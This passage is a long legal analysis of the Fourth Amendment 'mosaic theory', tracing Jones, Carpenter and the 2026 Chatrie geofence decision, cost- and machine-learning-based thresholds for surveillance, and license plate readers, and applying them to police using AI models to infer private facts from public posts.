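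The second reason was that the whole reveals more than its parts, as a rap sheet does. One of Ginsburg's examples resembled the pregnancy prediction. He wrote that a trip to a gynecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby supply store a few weeks later "tells a different story". He thought absences could be revealing too, and compared them to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. The police in the earlier example also relied on an absence when they noticed that the woman had stopped mentioning wine.

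On the day of the ruling, Kerr gave the approach its name in search law in the Volokh Conspiracy post *D.C. Circuit Introduces "Mosaic Theory" Of Fourth Amendment* and called it potentially revolutionary.

Chief Judge David Sentelle dissented when the full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear *United States of America v. Antoine Jones* (2010). He argued that a driver who has no expectation of privacy in any one trip has none in a month of trips, because the "sum of an infinite number of zero-value parts is also zero".

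As a description of evidence, this is wrong, because clues multiply. Suppose that 3% of the women in a town are pregnant, and that each of several clues is four times as common among pregnant women as among others. If the clues are independent, the odds that a woman who shows *n* of them is pregnant are:

odds = (3 / 97) × 4ⁿ

Any one clue raises the probability only from 3% to 11%, but two together raise it to 33%, three to 66% and four to 89%.

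Sentelle had a better legal argument. He granted that the whole might reveal more than its parts, but he did not see how this could give Jones an expectation of privacy that he otherwise lacked. He added that the same reasoning would apply to officers who watched someone in person for a month. The judges who decided *Maynard* replied only that they had not ruled on that situation. If a search depends entirely on what the police learn, a detective who learns the same facts by watching also conducts one. Anyone who wants to treat a tracker or an AI model differently therefore needs a further reason.

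### Two reasons in *Jones*

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012). All nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search. The majority relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the tracker to the car, so it did not need to decide whether the tracking alone was a search. But five justices, in two concurring opinions, thought that long-term tracking could be a search.

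Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who also joined the majority, was concerned with what a person's combined movements reveal. A GPS record can show trips to a psychiatrist, a union meeting, a mosque or an abortion clinic. She would have considered whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn about their politics, religion and sex lives "more or less at will".

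Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, argued that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Alito thought that people reasonably expected to be free of such long surveillance in investigations of most crimes, though perhaps not of extraordinary ones. He accepted short-term tracking and did not specify when tracking becomes a search, but he wrote that the police had "surely" crossed the line before four weeks.

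The opinions overlap, since Sotomayor also worried that GPS is so cheap and secret that police budgets and public hostility won't limit its use. But the two reasons lead to different results for the woman whose posts the police analyzed. Alito's reason would help her mainly if the police analyzed every woman in town, since a detective could read one woman's posts in an afternoon. Sotomayor's reason could help her even if the police analyzed only her posts, because a model lets officials infer her health or religion more or less at will.

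A court would first have to extend either reason from secret tracking to published writing. Ginsburg's argument about the unlikely stranger doesn't fit a public profile, because a follower may well have seen every post and the website has already collected them on one page. The comparison with a rap sheet fits better if the woman wrote under different names on several sites and the police combined the posts.

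### The questions a court would have to answer

In his 2012 article, Kerr argued that the mosaic theory was a radical change, because courts had always examined an investigation one step at a time. In *Arizona v. Hicks*, for example, the Supreme Court had treated moving the turntable and recording its serial number as separate acts. If courts were to judge many steps together, they would have to decide which steps belong to the group. Suppose that seven days of tracking amount to a search. Most of the problems he raised about tracking have counterparts for posts:

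| Question | Kerr's examples | A counterpart for posts |
|---|---|---|
| How long is too long? | A tracker that records for one hour a day over 28 days: is this 28 days or 28 hours? | A year of posts: is this 12 long essays or 5,000 short remarks? |
| Which tools count? | Phone records, drones, license plate cameras, officers on foot, card statements | Photographs, lists of friends, posts by relatives |
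| How should courts group them? | State police track a car for five days, and federal agents then track it for five more | One agency analyzes her posts and another her photographs |
| When does the clock reset? | Police track a car for five days, give up, and track it for three more days a few years later | Police save her posts and run a new model on them two years later |

Kerr also pointed out that courts would have to decide whether a mosaic forms when the police collect enough data, combine it or analyze it. Alito wrote of officers who "monitor and catalogue" movements, and Sotomayor of movements that officials record and aggregate. Cataloguing and aggregating happen after the police have collected the data, so the theory could give judges a reason to look beyond the collection itself. That is a large part of its appeal for anyone challenging a model's deduction. But neither justice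 explained how much analysis would be necessary.

The theory also makes it hard to decide what evidence to exclude. Suppose the police learn of a crime on the second day of a ten-day tracking operation, and the tracking becomes a search on the seventh. A court would have to decide whether to suppress evidence that was lawful when the officers obtained it. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a student note in the *Texas Law Review*, notes that officers may not learn that they needed a warrant until after they have gone without one.

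Kerr thought courts should reject the theory. He argued that if a new technique gives the police too much power, judges should hold that using it is always a search, as they did with the recorder in *Katz*. He found it telling that the theory's supporters had not answered his questions, and that one group had dismissed them by writing that answering such puzzles "is why we have judges".

Some of these difficulties are ordinary ones that courts can handle by choosing a somewhat arbitrary number. Christopher Slobogin, who drafted a statute based on the mosaic theory, proposed a limit of 48 hours for some surveillance, borrowed from the time police may hold an arrested person before a judge must review the case. Kerr's more serious objection was that courts work slowly, so by the time they had settled the rules for one technology, the police would have moved on to another. About three decades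 passed between the beeper in *Knotts* and the tracker in *Jones*, whereas AI companies now release new models every few weeks.

### Using machine learning to find the threshold

Bellovin, two other computer scientists and the law professor Renée Hutchins proposed a way to decide when location tracking has lasted too long. An analyst would train a model on many people's location records to predict a private fact, such as religion, and plot its accuracy against the hours of tracking. If accuracy rises at a steady rate, each additional hour reveals about as much as the last. If the curve bends sharply upward, the police have begun to learn much more from each additional hour, and a mosaic has formed.

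The analyst would find the bend using the curve's second derivative, which measures how quickly the slope changes. Bellovin and colleagues illustrated this with invented data, in which the second derivative rose most between 96 and 108 hours, so they placed the mosaic at about 108 hours, or four and a half days.

They also found such bends in a real study of mobile phone data by Yaniv Altshuler and colleagues (2012). Predictions of ethnicity improved sharply after about five weeks and again after about 27. Predictions of whether someone was born in America improved at around 20 days, and identification of a person's partner improved after five days. The point at which phone data becomes revealing therefore depends on what the police want to know.

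A bend shows that the police are learning faster, but not that they have learned enough to invade someone's privacy. For that, Bellovin and colleagues suggested a threshold of 50% probability. They adapted it from a measure called l-diversity, the number of possible answers among which the true one remains hidden. If a model gives an answer with probability *p*, then:

*l* = 1 / *p*, rounded down to a whole number

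At 40%, *l* is 2, so the true answer is still partly hidden. Above 50%, *l* is 1 and the answer is no longer hidden. The police would then need a warrant if the law protects that kind of fact.

The threshold ignores the base rate. Police learn a great deal from a model that raises the estimated chance that a woman is pregnant from 3% to 40%, but that result falls below the threshold. A 51% estimate of someone's sex exceeds it, even though it adds almost nothing to what the police already knew. A better measure would compare the model's estimate with what the police could have guessed beforehand.

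Nobody had run the full experiment, and Bellovin and colleagues were not certain that anyone could. In the meantime, they proposed requiring a warrant for more than a week of tracking, because people's movements tend to repeat weekly. In one study, a person's location was a good predictor of where they would be exactly a week later. In *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014), a reply to criticism from Kerr, Bellovin accepted that the limit was "not firm". The limit is also based on predictability, which is the wrong measure of how much tracking reveals. Someone who goes only to the office and the supermarket may be perfectly predictable after a week without having revealed anything intimate. One visit to a clinic can reveal a great deal about a person, even if their movements follow no pattern.

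Bellovin and colleagues saw that any limit would become outdated, because it depends on the training data, the algorithm and the question. They wanted experts to reconsider it at least every few years, and they thought the rules should account for police running future algorithms on old data. To connect their proposal with existing law, they called machine learning a "sense-enhancing technology" under *Kyllo*, but this stretches the term, since the tracker does the sensing, not the algorithm.

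### Putting a price on surveillance

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, supplied the figures that Alito's argument lacked. They estimated what it would cost the FBI to track one suspect continuously for 28 days, assuming that an agent costs $50 an hour:

| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275.00 | $184,800 |
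| Beeper, with two agents in one car | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

They used these figures to derive a rule of thumb that using a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. This fits the earlier cases. Pursuit with five cars cost only about 2.6 times as much as using a beeper, and the Supreme Court found no search in *Knotts*. Using a beeper cost nearly 300 times as much as GPS, and five justices were troubled by the tracking in *Jones*.

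The rule is easier to apply than Alito's opinion, but the two don't quite match. Over a single day, GPS tracking cost $10.00 an hour and a beeper $113.33, so under the rule even one day of GPS tracking is a search, though Alito would probably have called that short-term. The one-day result also depends on Bankston and Soltani's assumption that two agents would need an hour to install either device and another hour to remove it. If each job took 75 minutes, the beeper would cost only 9.6 times as much as GPS, and one day of tracking would no longer be a search.

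Applying the rule to AI requires counting the cost of reviewing data, because Bankston and Soltani counted only the cost of acquiring location data. Public posts were already cheap to collect before language models existed, and the models save the time it takes to read them. If a detective paid $50 an hour needed three hours to study an account, the review would cost $150. The agent that Lermen and colleagues tested cost $1 to $4 per profile, or about 38 to 150 times less. If a court counted the cost of analysis, this difference would easily satisfy the rule.

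But so would much ordinary software. A keyword search through a million lawfully seized emails costs far less than a tenth as much as reading them all, and few people would call each query a Fourth Amendment search for that reason alone. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court said that it had "never equated police efficiency with unconstitutionality". Bankston and Soltani answered that they objected only to radical increases in police power. Cost is good evidence of such an increase, but a court would also have to consider what the police can learn.

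The result also depends on the baseline. If the price of running a model halves four times, it falls to a sixteenth of the original, but no single halving cuts it to a tenth. Bankston and Soltani would compare a technique with the previous generation of technology, so a court would have to decide where one generation of AI ends and the next begins.

### When one photograph is enough

*A Shattered Looking Glass*, by the law professors David Gray and Danielle Citron, describes the mosaic theory as the view that people have reasonable expectations of privacy in "certain quantities of information" even when they have none in the individual pieces. Quantity was a reasonable guide in *Jones*, because the police usually learn more about a driver from a month of tracking than from a day.

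The mosaic theory is a poor guide when a model can infer more from each item. In the calculation above, each clue was four times as common among pregnant women, so the police needed three clues to reach 66%. If a model notices a detail in one photograph that is 64 times as common among pregnant women, that detail alone is enough to reach 66%. The police then have only one piece, so there is no mosaic. Ginsburg's argument that no stranger would ever see the whole no longer applies, because anyone who looked at the photograph saw all of it. This is plausible because models can already place some single photographs within a kilometer of where they were taken.

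A numerical limit would also become outdated quickly. Suppose a court allows the police to analyze up to 200 posts without a warrant, because current models need more than that to detect a pregnancy. A year later, a new model needs only 20. The police can then make the prediction while obeying the limit, and they can also run the new model on files of 150 posts that they collected lawfully under the old one. A court could not easily call the original downloads searches, because whether an act is a search does not depend on what the police later learn from it.

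Judges could follow Bellovin and colleagues and allow for future algorithms when they set the limit on posts. But nobody knows how little data a future model will need, so a cautious judge would set the limit close to zero. Or judges could treat each run of a model as a separate event, as the Second Circuit did with queries of stored messages in *Hasbajrami*. A court could then assess the model the police actually used, but its test would no longer be based on the number of posts.

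Sotomayor's reasoning withstands these problems better than any time limit, because under it the amount of data matters only as a sign of what the government can find out. Her concern is the same if officials can learn from one photograph what once took them a month of tracking. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* reads *Carpenter*, the 2018 phone-location case, as supporting a similar approach, in which courts first decide whether a type of data could reveal private life when someone combines enough of it, and only then whether the police obtained enough in the case at hand. AI weakens only the second step, and in *Chatrie* the Supreme Court refused to excuse the government on the ground that it had looked at only two hours of movements.

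The first step alone covers too much. A model might deduce something sensitive from almost any public writing, and a court can hardly require a warrant whenever an officer reads a post.

Alito's reason could supply a limit if courts count people instead of posts. Judge Richard Posner anticipated this in a 2007 case about GPS tracking, quoted by Bankston and Soltani. He thought it too early to rule that mass tracking could never be a search merely because it was "an efficient alternative to hiring another 10 million police officers". Gray and Citron, quoted in *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, would have courts consider whether a technology "has the capacity to facilitate broad programs of indiscriminate surveillance". A language model has that capacity, but a rule covering every use of one would also apply to a detective summarizing a single witness statement with it.

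A rule based on how many people the police ran through the model would avoid this and would not go out of date when a better model appeared. Judges would still have to choose the number and decide whether ten small runs count as one large one, which is Kerr's grouping problem again. The rule also would not help the woman if the police analyzed only her account.

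## Phone location records: Carpenter and Chatrie

The U.S. Supreme Court has never adopted the mosaic theory by name, but twice since *Jones* it has decided whether police conduct a search when they get records of someone's movements from a company. It protected a week of records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and two hours in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A judge ruling on the woman's posts would look closely at both cases, because the justices considered what the government can learn from a large store of data that someone else has already collected.

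### A week of cell-site records

A mobile phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, called cell sites, and the phone company keeps a time-stamped record of each connection. This cell-site location information (CSLI) shows roughly where the phone was. Companies keep it for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network.

As the Supreme Court recounted, police arrested four men over robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in Detroit. One of them confessed, identified 15 accomplices and gave police some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors then got court orders for Timothy Carpenter's phone records under the Stored Communications Act, which requires less than the probable cause needed for a warrant. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018) reports that one company produced 127 days of records and another produced two days, totaling 12,898 location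 points. The records placed his phone near the robberies.

The Court held by five votes to four that this was a search. Drawing on the *Jones* concurrences, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements", including those in public. He thought phone records more intrusive than a tracker on a car, because people leave their cars but carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police can also use the records to look into the past. They must decide whom to follow before attaching a GPS tracker, but phone companies record every customer's location, so whoever later becomes a suspect "has effectively been tailed every moment of every day". Police can reconstruct these movements at almost no cost.

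The phone companies already had the records, so the government relied on the third-party doctrine. Roberts left *Miller* and *Smith* in place but refused to extend them to CSLI because it reveals far more than canceled checks or dialed numbers. He also reasoned that customers do not "share" CSLI in the usual sense, since a phone produces it automatically and few people can manage without one.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It did not cover real-time tracking, ordinary tools such as security cameras, or tower dumps, which are records of every device that connected to a cell tower during some interval. It also left open whether police could get less than seven days of records without conducting a search. The seven-day figure came from an order prosecutors had obtained for records from the second company, which produced only two days' worth. Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, called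 the result an "arbitrary 6-day cutoff".

### Type of data first, then amount

Lower courts soon had to rule on shorter periods. *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* contrasts two New York decisions. In *People v. Edwards* (2019), the court found no search, comparing two days of records to "a single snapshot" of someone on the street. The court in *People v. Simpson* (2018) did find a search, because it thought the difference between three days and seven was too small to matter.

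The note argues that many courts were asking the two questions it had found in *Carpenter*, first what type of data was involved and then how much. In *Sims v. State* (2019), for example, Texas's highest criminal court accepted that real-time phone tracking could invade privacy, but held that less than three hours of it had not. The Washington Supreme Court dropped the second question in *State v. Muhammad* (2019). It saw "no rational point to draw the line", so it held that real-time tracking is always a search.

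For other data, the first question usually decided the case. One federal court held in *United States v. Chavez* that getting non-public Facebook data is always a search. In *United States v. Hood*, the First Circuit found no search when the government obtained IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet, because an address does not itself convey a location. By March 2021, only 15 Fourth Amendment decisions since *Carpenter* had used the word "mosaic." Tokson (2020), in *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter*, drew on a database of every available decision that cited *Carpenter*. He called the term confusing and observed that judges usually weighed the amount of data or the length of the surveillance without using it.

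The two-step reading suits inference fairly well, because a judge has to consider what someone could deduce from the data before counting how much of it the police took. But what someone could deduce can change as software improves. In *United States v. Kidd*, a federal judge in New York thought that IP addresses might reveal location about as precisely as CSLI does, and ruled against the defendant only because he had offered no evidence of it. If a better model later supplied that evidence, the same type of data would pass the first step.

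### A robbery and a circle on a map

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and security footage suggested he had been talking on a phone as he approached, but the police could not identify him. To find a suspect, they used a geofence warrant, which orders a company to disclose which devices were in a given area at a given time.

Their warrant went to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position every two minutes or so for more than 500 million users. The police drew a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union. Google then gave them information in three steps:

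| Step | Users | Period | Area | What Google provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 4:20 to 5:20 p.m. | Inside the circle | Locations without names |
| 2 | 9 | 3:50 to 5:50 p.m. | Anywhere | Locations without names |
| 3 | 3 | | | Names, email addresses, phone numbers |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area straight after it.

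The data in the first two steps had no names attached, but the police may be able to infer a name from a precise trail. If a phone leaves a credit union and stops at a house, the address suggests whose phone it is. De Montjoye found that four points in place and time single out most people, which suggests that the missing names did little to protect the nine users whose wider movements Google disclosed. This is a good reason to treat the second step more strictly than the first. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) reports that Judge Nicole Berner of the Fourth Circuit saw no search at the first step but would have required a warrant for the other two. The full court divided seven to seven on whether there had been a search, and upheld Chatrie's conviction in a one-sentence opinion.

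On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the police had searched Chatrie when they obtained his location data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons, and Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett dissented.

Kagan thought the case for protecting Location History was at least as strong as the case for protecting CSLI in *Carpenter*. CSLI placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, while Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 meters. If 20 meters is the radius of a circle, the smallest area in *Carpenter* was more than 250 times as large. Location History also made about 720 records a day, compared with an average of 101 for Carpenter's phone. It could estimate which floor of a building someone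 was on. Users treated it as a journal that they could consult and edit, whereas hardly anyone knows that CSLI exists.

But the police took very little of this data. At one reading every two minutes, two hours of Chatrie's movements come to about 60 location points, compared with nearly 13,000 in *Carpenter*.

### No grace period

The government mainly argued that two hours is too short to matter, a position *Carpenter* had left open. It wanted police to be able to collect some hours of location data without any constitutional limit. Kagan answered that even two hours can be revealing, since officers can start with a place and ask who came to a gun show or a political rally.

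More broadly, she denied that the Fourth Amendment applies only once an intrusion "goes too far". In her example from *Kyllo*, an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees nothing but a rug has still searched the house. She also asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from 6 a.m. to noon and then from 12:30 to 6:30 p.m., and whether state and federal investigators could each take six hours. Kerr had put much the same questions to supporters of the mosaic theory in 2012. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, supported the government but urged the Court not to rely on the short duration.

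This part of the opinion has a gap. The rug example works because everything in a house is protected, even a rug, however little an officer sees. Movements in public had no such history of protection. *Carpenter* protected them because there were so many, so it is odd to treat the number as irrelevant. Gorsuch similarly asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for an hour or two should invade his privacy when an officer could have tailed him for just as long without conducting a search.

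### What the police could have taken

Kagan answered Gorsuch that an officer with Location History can choose from an "all-encompassing database". In her view, the danger is that the government can get at everything a phone user has done, in public and in private. That gives it "a virtual panopticon", a term taken from a prison design in which a guard can watch any inmate at any time. Using hindsight to pick a few hours makes the data more useful to officials without reducing the threat to everyone else.

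A detective who follows a man for two hours has to choose the hours in advance and may see only a trip to the supermarket. An officer with access to a year of Location History also ends up with two hours of movements, but can choose from 4,380 two-hour blocks and pick the one in which the crime occurred, for any of hundreds of millions of people.

Alito replied that the police had never had access to the database. Google had searched its own files and produced a spreadsheet of where a few people had been around the time of the robbery, and the warrant allowed no more than that. Kagan pointed out that if obtaining the data were not a search, the police would not need a warrant, and the Constitution would not stop them from asking for more next time. She was right, because a court cannot rely on a warrant's limits to conclude that the police did not need a warrant.

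The argument is harder to limit than Kagan suggested. Banks, retailers and search engines also keep enormous records, and an officer could pick a revealing hour from them. If the danger lies in what the government could look up, these companies' customers face it too.

### Why *Knotts* did not help the government

In *Knotts* (1983), the police followed a car for hours with the help of a beeper, and the Court found no search. Kagan gave two reasons why that ruling did not settle Chatrie's case. First, the beeper was rudimentary, and the *Knotts* Court had said that "different constitutional principles" might apply to more sweeping surveillance. Second, the beeper stayed on public roads, where anyone could see the car, but a phone goes indoors with its owner. The Court had held in *Karo* that monitoring even a beeper inside a house was a search. Location History can place a person in a house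 far more reliably than a beeper can, so Kagan thought obtaining it must also be a search.

The government's lawyer conceded at oral argument that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but said that Chatrie had not gone home. Justice Kagan thought this concession defeated the government's case, because an officer cannot know beforehand where the data will lead.

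Alito objected that the circle was centered on a credit union, a public place. If the police happened to learn something about a private place, he would have excluded that evidence and kept the rest, as the Court had done in *Karo*. His objection fit the facts poorly, because the circle also included a church, and the second step, which had no geographical limit, showed people traveling to homes, a school and a hospital.

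This second distinction leaves governments an argument for technologies that observe only public places, such as license plate readers.

### Has the mosaic theory ended or moved?

Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* suggests that the decision may end the mosaic theory in practice. Courts had struggled over whether collecting two days of data was a search, and now two hours are enough to make it one. A good deal supports this reading, including the absence of the word "mosaic" from all five opinions. In a case about phone location, a defense lawyer no longer has to show what the data reveal in combination, and a judge no longer has to pick a number of days. Kerr had wanted this kind of rule in place of the theory.

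*Chatrie* can also be read as moving the theory from the data the police took to the database it came from. A record that a man's phone was near a credit union on a Monday afternoon reveals almost nothing, and an officer on the pavement could have seen him there. The majority protected the record because it belonged to a collection that would expose most of his life, and because the police could have reached the rest just as easily. In terms of the two-step reading, the Court kept the first question, about the type of data, and abandoned the second, about the amount. The Washington Supreme Court had done the same in *Muhammad*.

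This reading explains the opinion better. Without some idea of aggregation, the majority could not say why officers may watch a man from a parked car for two hours but need a warrant for two hours of records. On this reading, the older form of the theory could also survive where police put up a new camera outside a house. They have no stored footage to pick from, so a judge may still have to decide how long they can leave the camera there. As a result, people may now have more constitutional privacy in what they do on their phones than in what they do at home, as Kerr remarks in Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Orin Kerr on Court's Decision Requiring Warrant for Google Location Data*.

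### Turning on a feature

In *Carpenter*, the Court said that phone users do not choose to create cell-site records. The government argued that Location History was different because users had to turn it on, and only about a third of Google's account holders had done so. Kerr agreed in his brief that this choice defeated Chatrie's claim.

Kagan thought users had little real choice about turning the feature on. Google asked repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, and did not say in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them. She also doubted that the number of users could settle the question. The government had said the case would be "much closer" if 80% of account holders had turned the feature on. A court would then have to decide what happens when an app becomes less popular, or when nearly everyone of one age uses it and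 nobody else does.

She added that almost everything people do on a smartphone, such as sending an email or saving a photograph, requires some kind of opt-in. In her view, people do not give up their privacy to the police "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

That sentence could reach well beyond location. Alito asked whether the police now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments. He thought the third-party doctrine plainly covered all three, and that they could reveal as much about a person as a phone's movements. He noted that bank cards are about as hard to live without as phones, and that card records can show which clinics someone has visited and which religious groups they support. He also wondered what the rule would be for location data from Apple Pay. The majority did not answer. If the sentence about ordinary phone use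 means what it appears to mean, a payment made with a phone might be protected while the same payment made with a plastic card is not.

In the example, the department might give the model the woman's card payments and search history along with her posts. Under *Miller*, it might not need a warrant for the payments, but whether it would need one for the search history is now uncertain. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally, including the search terms that police sometimes ask Google to match to users. In July 2025, Google began keeping Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. *Chatrie* still matters for other companies because many other apps collect locations, including the one Starbucks customers use to order coffee.

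### Chatrie's data as his property

Gorsuch would have reached the same result by asking whether the location log was one of Chatrie's "effects", which he took to mean almost any kind of personal property. Google called the log "your" information in its terms and promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Chatrie could review, edit, export or delete it. Virginia's computer crime statute and the laws of many other states treat data as property. It did not matter that Google stored the log and could use it for some purposes, since people still own a car they leave with a valet or a dog they leave with a neighbor.

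This approach has one clear advantage for someone who objects to an inference, because it can treat examining data as a search. Gorsuch gave "search" its ordinary meaning, so he counted two at the beginning of the process, one when the government made Google look through the data and another when officers examined what Google found. On the same reasoning, police who ran a model over someone's private diary to find out whether she was pregnant would be searching it, even if they had obtained the diary lawfully.

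But ownership is a fragile basis for the protection, because a company can rewrite its terms. Phone customers would struggle to show that they own cell-site records, which they never see and cannot edit. In his *Carpenter* dissent, Gorsuch complained that the defendant had not properly pressed a property argument. Alito also objected that a man does not own the facts of where he went. In his example, if Chatrie had written and copyrighted a memoir about his crimes, the police could still have asked the proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. They would have learned the fact without touching his property.

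### The case against a search

Alito argued that Chatrie would have lost at almost any time in American history. Until the late nineteenth century, he wrote, an order to produce documents was not a search. He imagined a travel agency that kept a record of a client's road trips and used it to attract other customers. A grand jury could have demanded the record, and the client would have had no constitutional objection. Under *Miller*, the client would still lose, because he had given the agency the information for its own use. Google likewise used location data to sell advertising, and told users that it might share the data with law enforcement.

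He then argued that Chatrie should lose even under *Carpenter*, because the police obtained two hours of data instead of 127 days, looked for people near a credit union instead of following one man everywhere, and used a feature that most account holders did not use. Kagan considered the first comparison unfair because the Court had set the threshold in *Carpenter* at seven days, though two hours is still a small fraction of that.

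In a one-paragraph dissent, Barrett did not dispute *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy, because he had moved about in public and had chosen to let Google record his movements. Thomas joined only the part of Alito's opinion that said the Court should not have taken the case, so Alito and Barrett were the only justices to endorse the argument that there had been no search.

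Barrett's position is the most useful to the government in future cases, because a judge can adopt it without challenging any precedent before *Chatrie*. Such a judge could accept that *Chatrie* controls phone location and still find no search whenever people knowingly chose to disclose something, as the woman did when she posted.

### What the Fourth Circuit still has to decide

The Supreme Court did not rule on whether the warrant was valid. It left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether probable cause supported each of the three steps and whether the warrant described each step specifically enough.

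Whether the police had probable cause depends partly on what they needed it for. If the robber's phone was among the 19 in the circle, the chance that any one of those users was the robber was about 5%, rising to 11% among the nine and 33% among the three. If the police needed probable cause for each user, the first step would surely fail. But a magistrate normally asks whether the place to be searched contains evidence. If that place is Google's database, the first step looks much easier to justify, since the robber seemed to be on his phone. Judges would face the same choice if the police asked for a warrant to run a model over thousands of private accounts to find the author of a threat.

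Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have held at least the second and third steps unconstitutional. Under the warrant, officers would "attempt" to narrow the list, but the warrant gave no criteria and did not require them to succeed. They first asked for more data on all 19 users and settled for nine only because Google insisted. In his brief, Kerr defended the first step and called the second unclear.

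Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant too broad. The court has since set the case for argument, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026). It had issued no reported ruling by early December 2026.

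### Locations that no phone recorded

*Chatrie* protects "records about his cell phone's location", and the search takes place when the police obtain them. A model can sometimes infer where a person was without the police obtaining any such records from a company. Suppose the police download a year of dated photographs from the woman's public page, and a model infers from the buildings in the background that she was near a prenatal clinic on three Tuesdays.

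A location inferred from a photograph may be at least as precise as the evidence in *Carpenter*. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the best model placed about a quarter of the photographs within one kilometer. A circle of that radius covers about 1.2 square miles, well within the range of the areas in which CSLI placed Carpenter. The police would not know which answers were in the accurate quarter, though three matching answers would be more convincing than one.

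Her lawyer could start with *Carpenter*'s phrase "the whole of their physical movements". The phrase describes what a person does, not a type of record, so it arguably should not matter whether the government reconstructs the movements from phone data or from pictures. The photographs record past movements, cost very little to analyze, and show the insides of homes as well as streets. The Court also said that imprecise data can still be protected if the police can combine it with other information to deduce where someone went.

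The government's best answer is that the woman published the photographs. Kagan reasoned that people do not really share their Location History, because they do not want anyone else "to see or use it", but the woman did want people to see her pictures. She could reply that she did not want them to learn the address. To agree with her, a court would have to accept that someone can share an image and still keep private what a viewer could work out from it.

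The database argument is also weaker here, because the police can find only what she chose to post. One photograph a week gives them 52 location points a year, while Location History would hold about 260,000. A model would have to infer a great many more locations from her page before the government had anything like access to all her movements.

Kerr has proposed a test for applying *Carpenter* under which she would lose her case. Under his "source rule", as *The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps* describes it, the police conduct a search when they learn any fact from a protected type of record, even from a single entry. The same fact is unprotected if it comes from somewhere else. The rule is easy to apply and would cover a model's predictions from phone records, but it gives the police a reason to use public photographs instead of getting a warrant.

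A warrant might give the police two hours of a man's location data, from which a model predicts where he usually spends the rest of the week. He did not consent to the prediction, and the magistrate did not approve it. A court that measures the intrusion by what the government can find out, as the majority did with the database, could require the warrant to specify which predictions the police may make. But the majority was discussing existing records, and a judge could reasonably treat a prediction as only a conclusion drawn from evidence the police lawfully held.

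The police might also use location records from someone else's phone. If they have a warrant for the location history of the woman's partner, and her posts suggest that the two spent a weekend together, they can infer where she was as precisely as if they had tracked her. Alito observed in a footnote that defendants cannot object to a search on the ground that it violated another person's rights. She would probably have no claim, because the data came from her partner's account.

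## License plate readers and cameras in public places

In *Chatrie*, the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished *Knotts* partly because a phone goes indoors with its owner. A roadside camera records only what anyone standing there could see. A driver who objects to license plate readers therefore can't claim that any one sighting was private, and has to argue that the police conducted a search when they consulted a database that combines the sightings. The woman whose public posts the police fed to a language model would have to make a similar argument, and the license plate reader cases are the closest to hers.

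### How a plate-reader network works

An automated license plate reader (ALPR) is a camera system that records the plates, places and times of passing vehicles in a searchable database. The leading supplier, Flock Safety, has more than 120,000 cameras in the United States, according to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026). 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* reports that each camera takes between six and 12 timestamped images. Software reads the plate. It also records the vehicle's make, type, color and distinguishing features such as roof racks and bumper stickers, according to Coin Center's *Flock Is Different*. The system can alert officers when a wanted car passes, and officers can search past records, often including those of other police departments.

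Officers can search license plate reader records by plate to get a list of where a car has been, or by place and time to get a list of the cars that were there, much as a geofence warrant produces a list of phones. They can also search by description. The Congressional Research Service reports that one company advertises AI search for phrases like "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". Some companies also sell convoy searches, which find vehicles that repeatedly pass cameras close together and can suggest who travels with whom.

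Police can start a description search without a suspect. In *United States v. Martin*, a robbery case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, they used details of a vehicle to find its plate. If they can also search for a particular bumper sticker, they can compile a list of drivers who probably support a candidate or belong to a church. No one on the road could have compiled that list, even though every driver displayed the sticker publicly.

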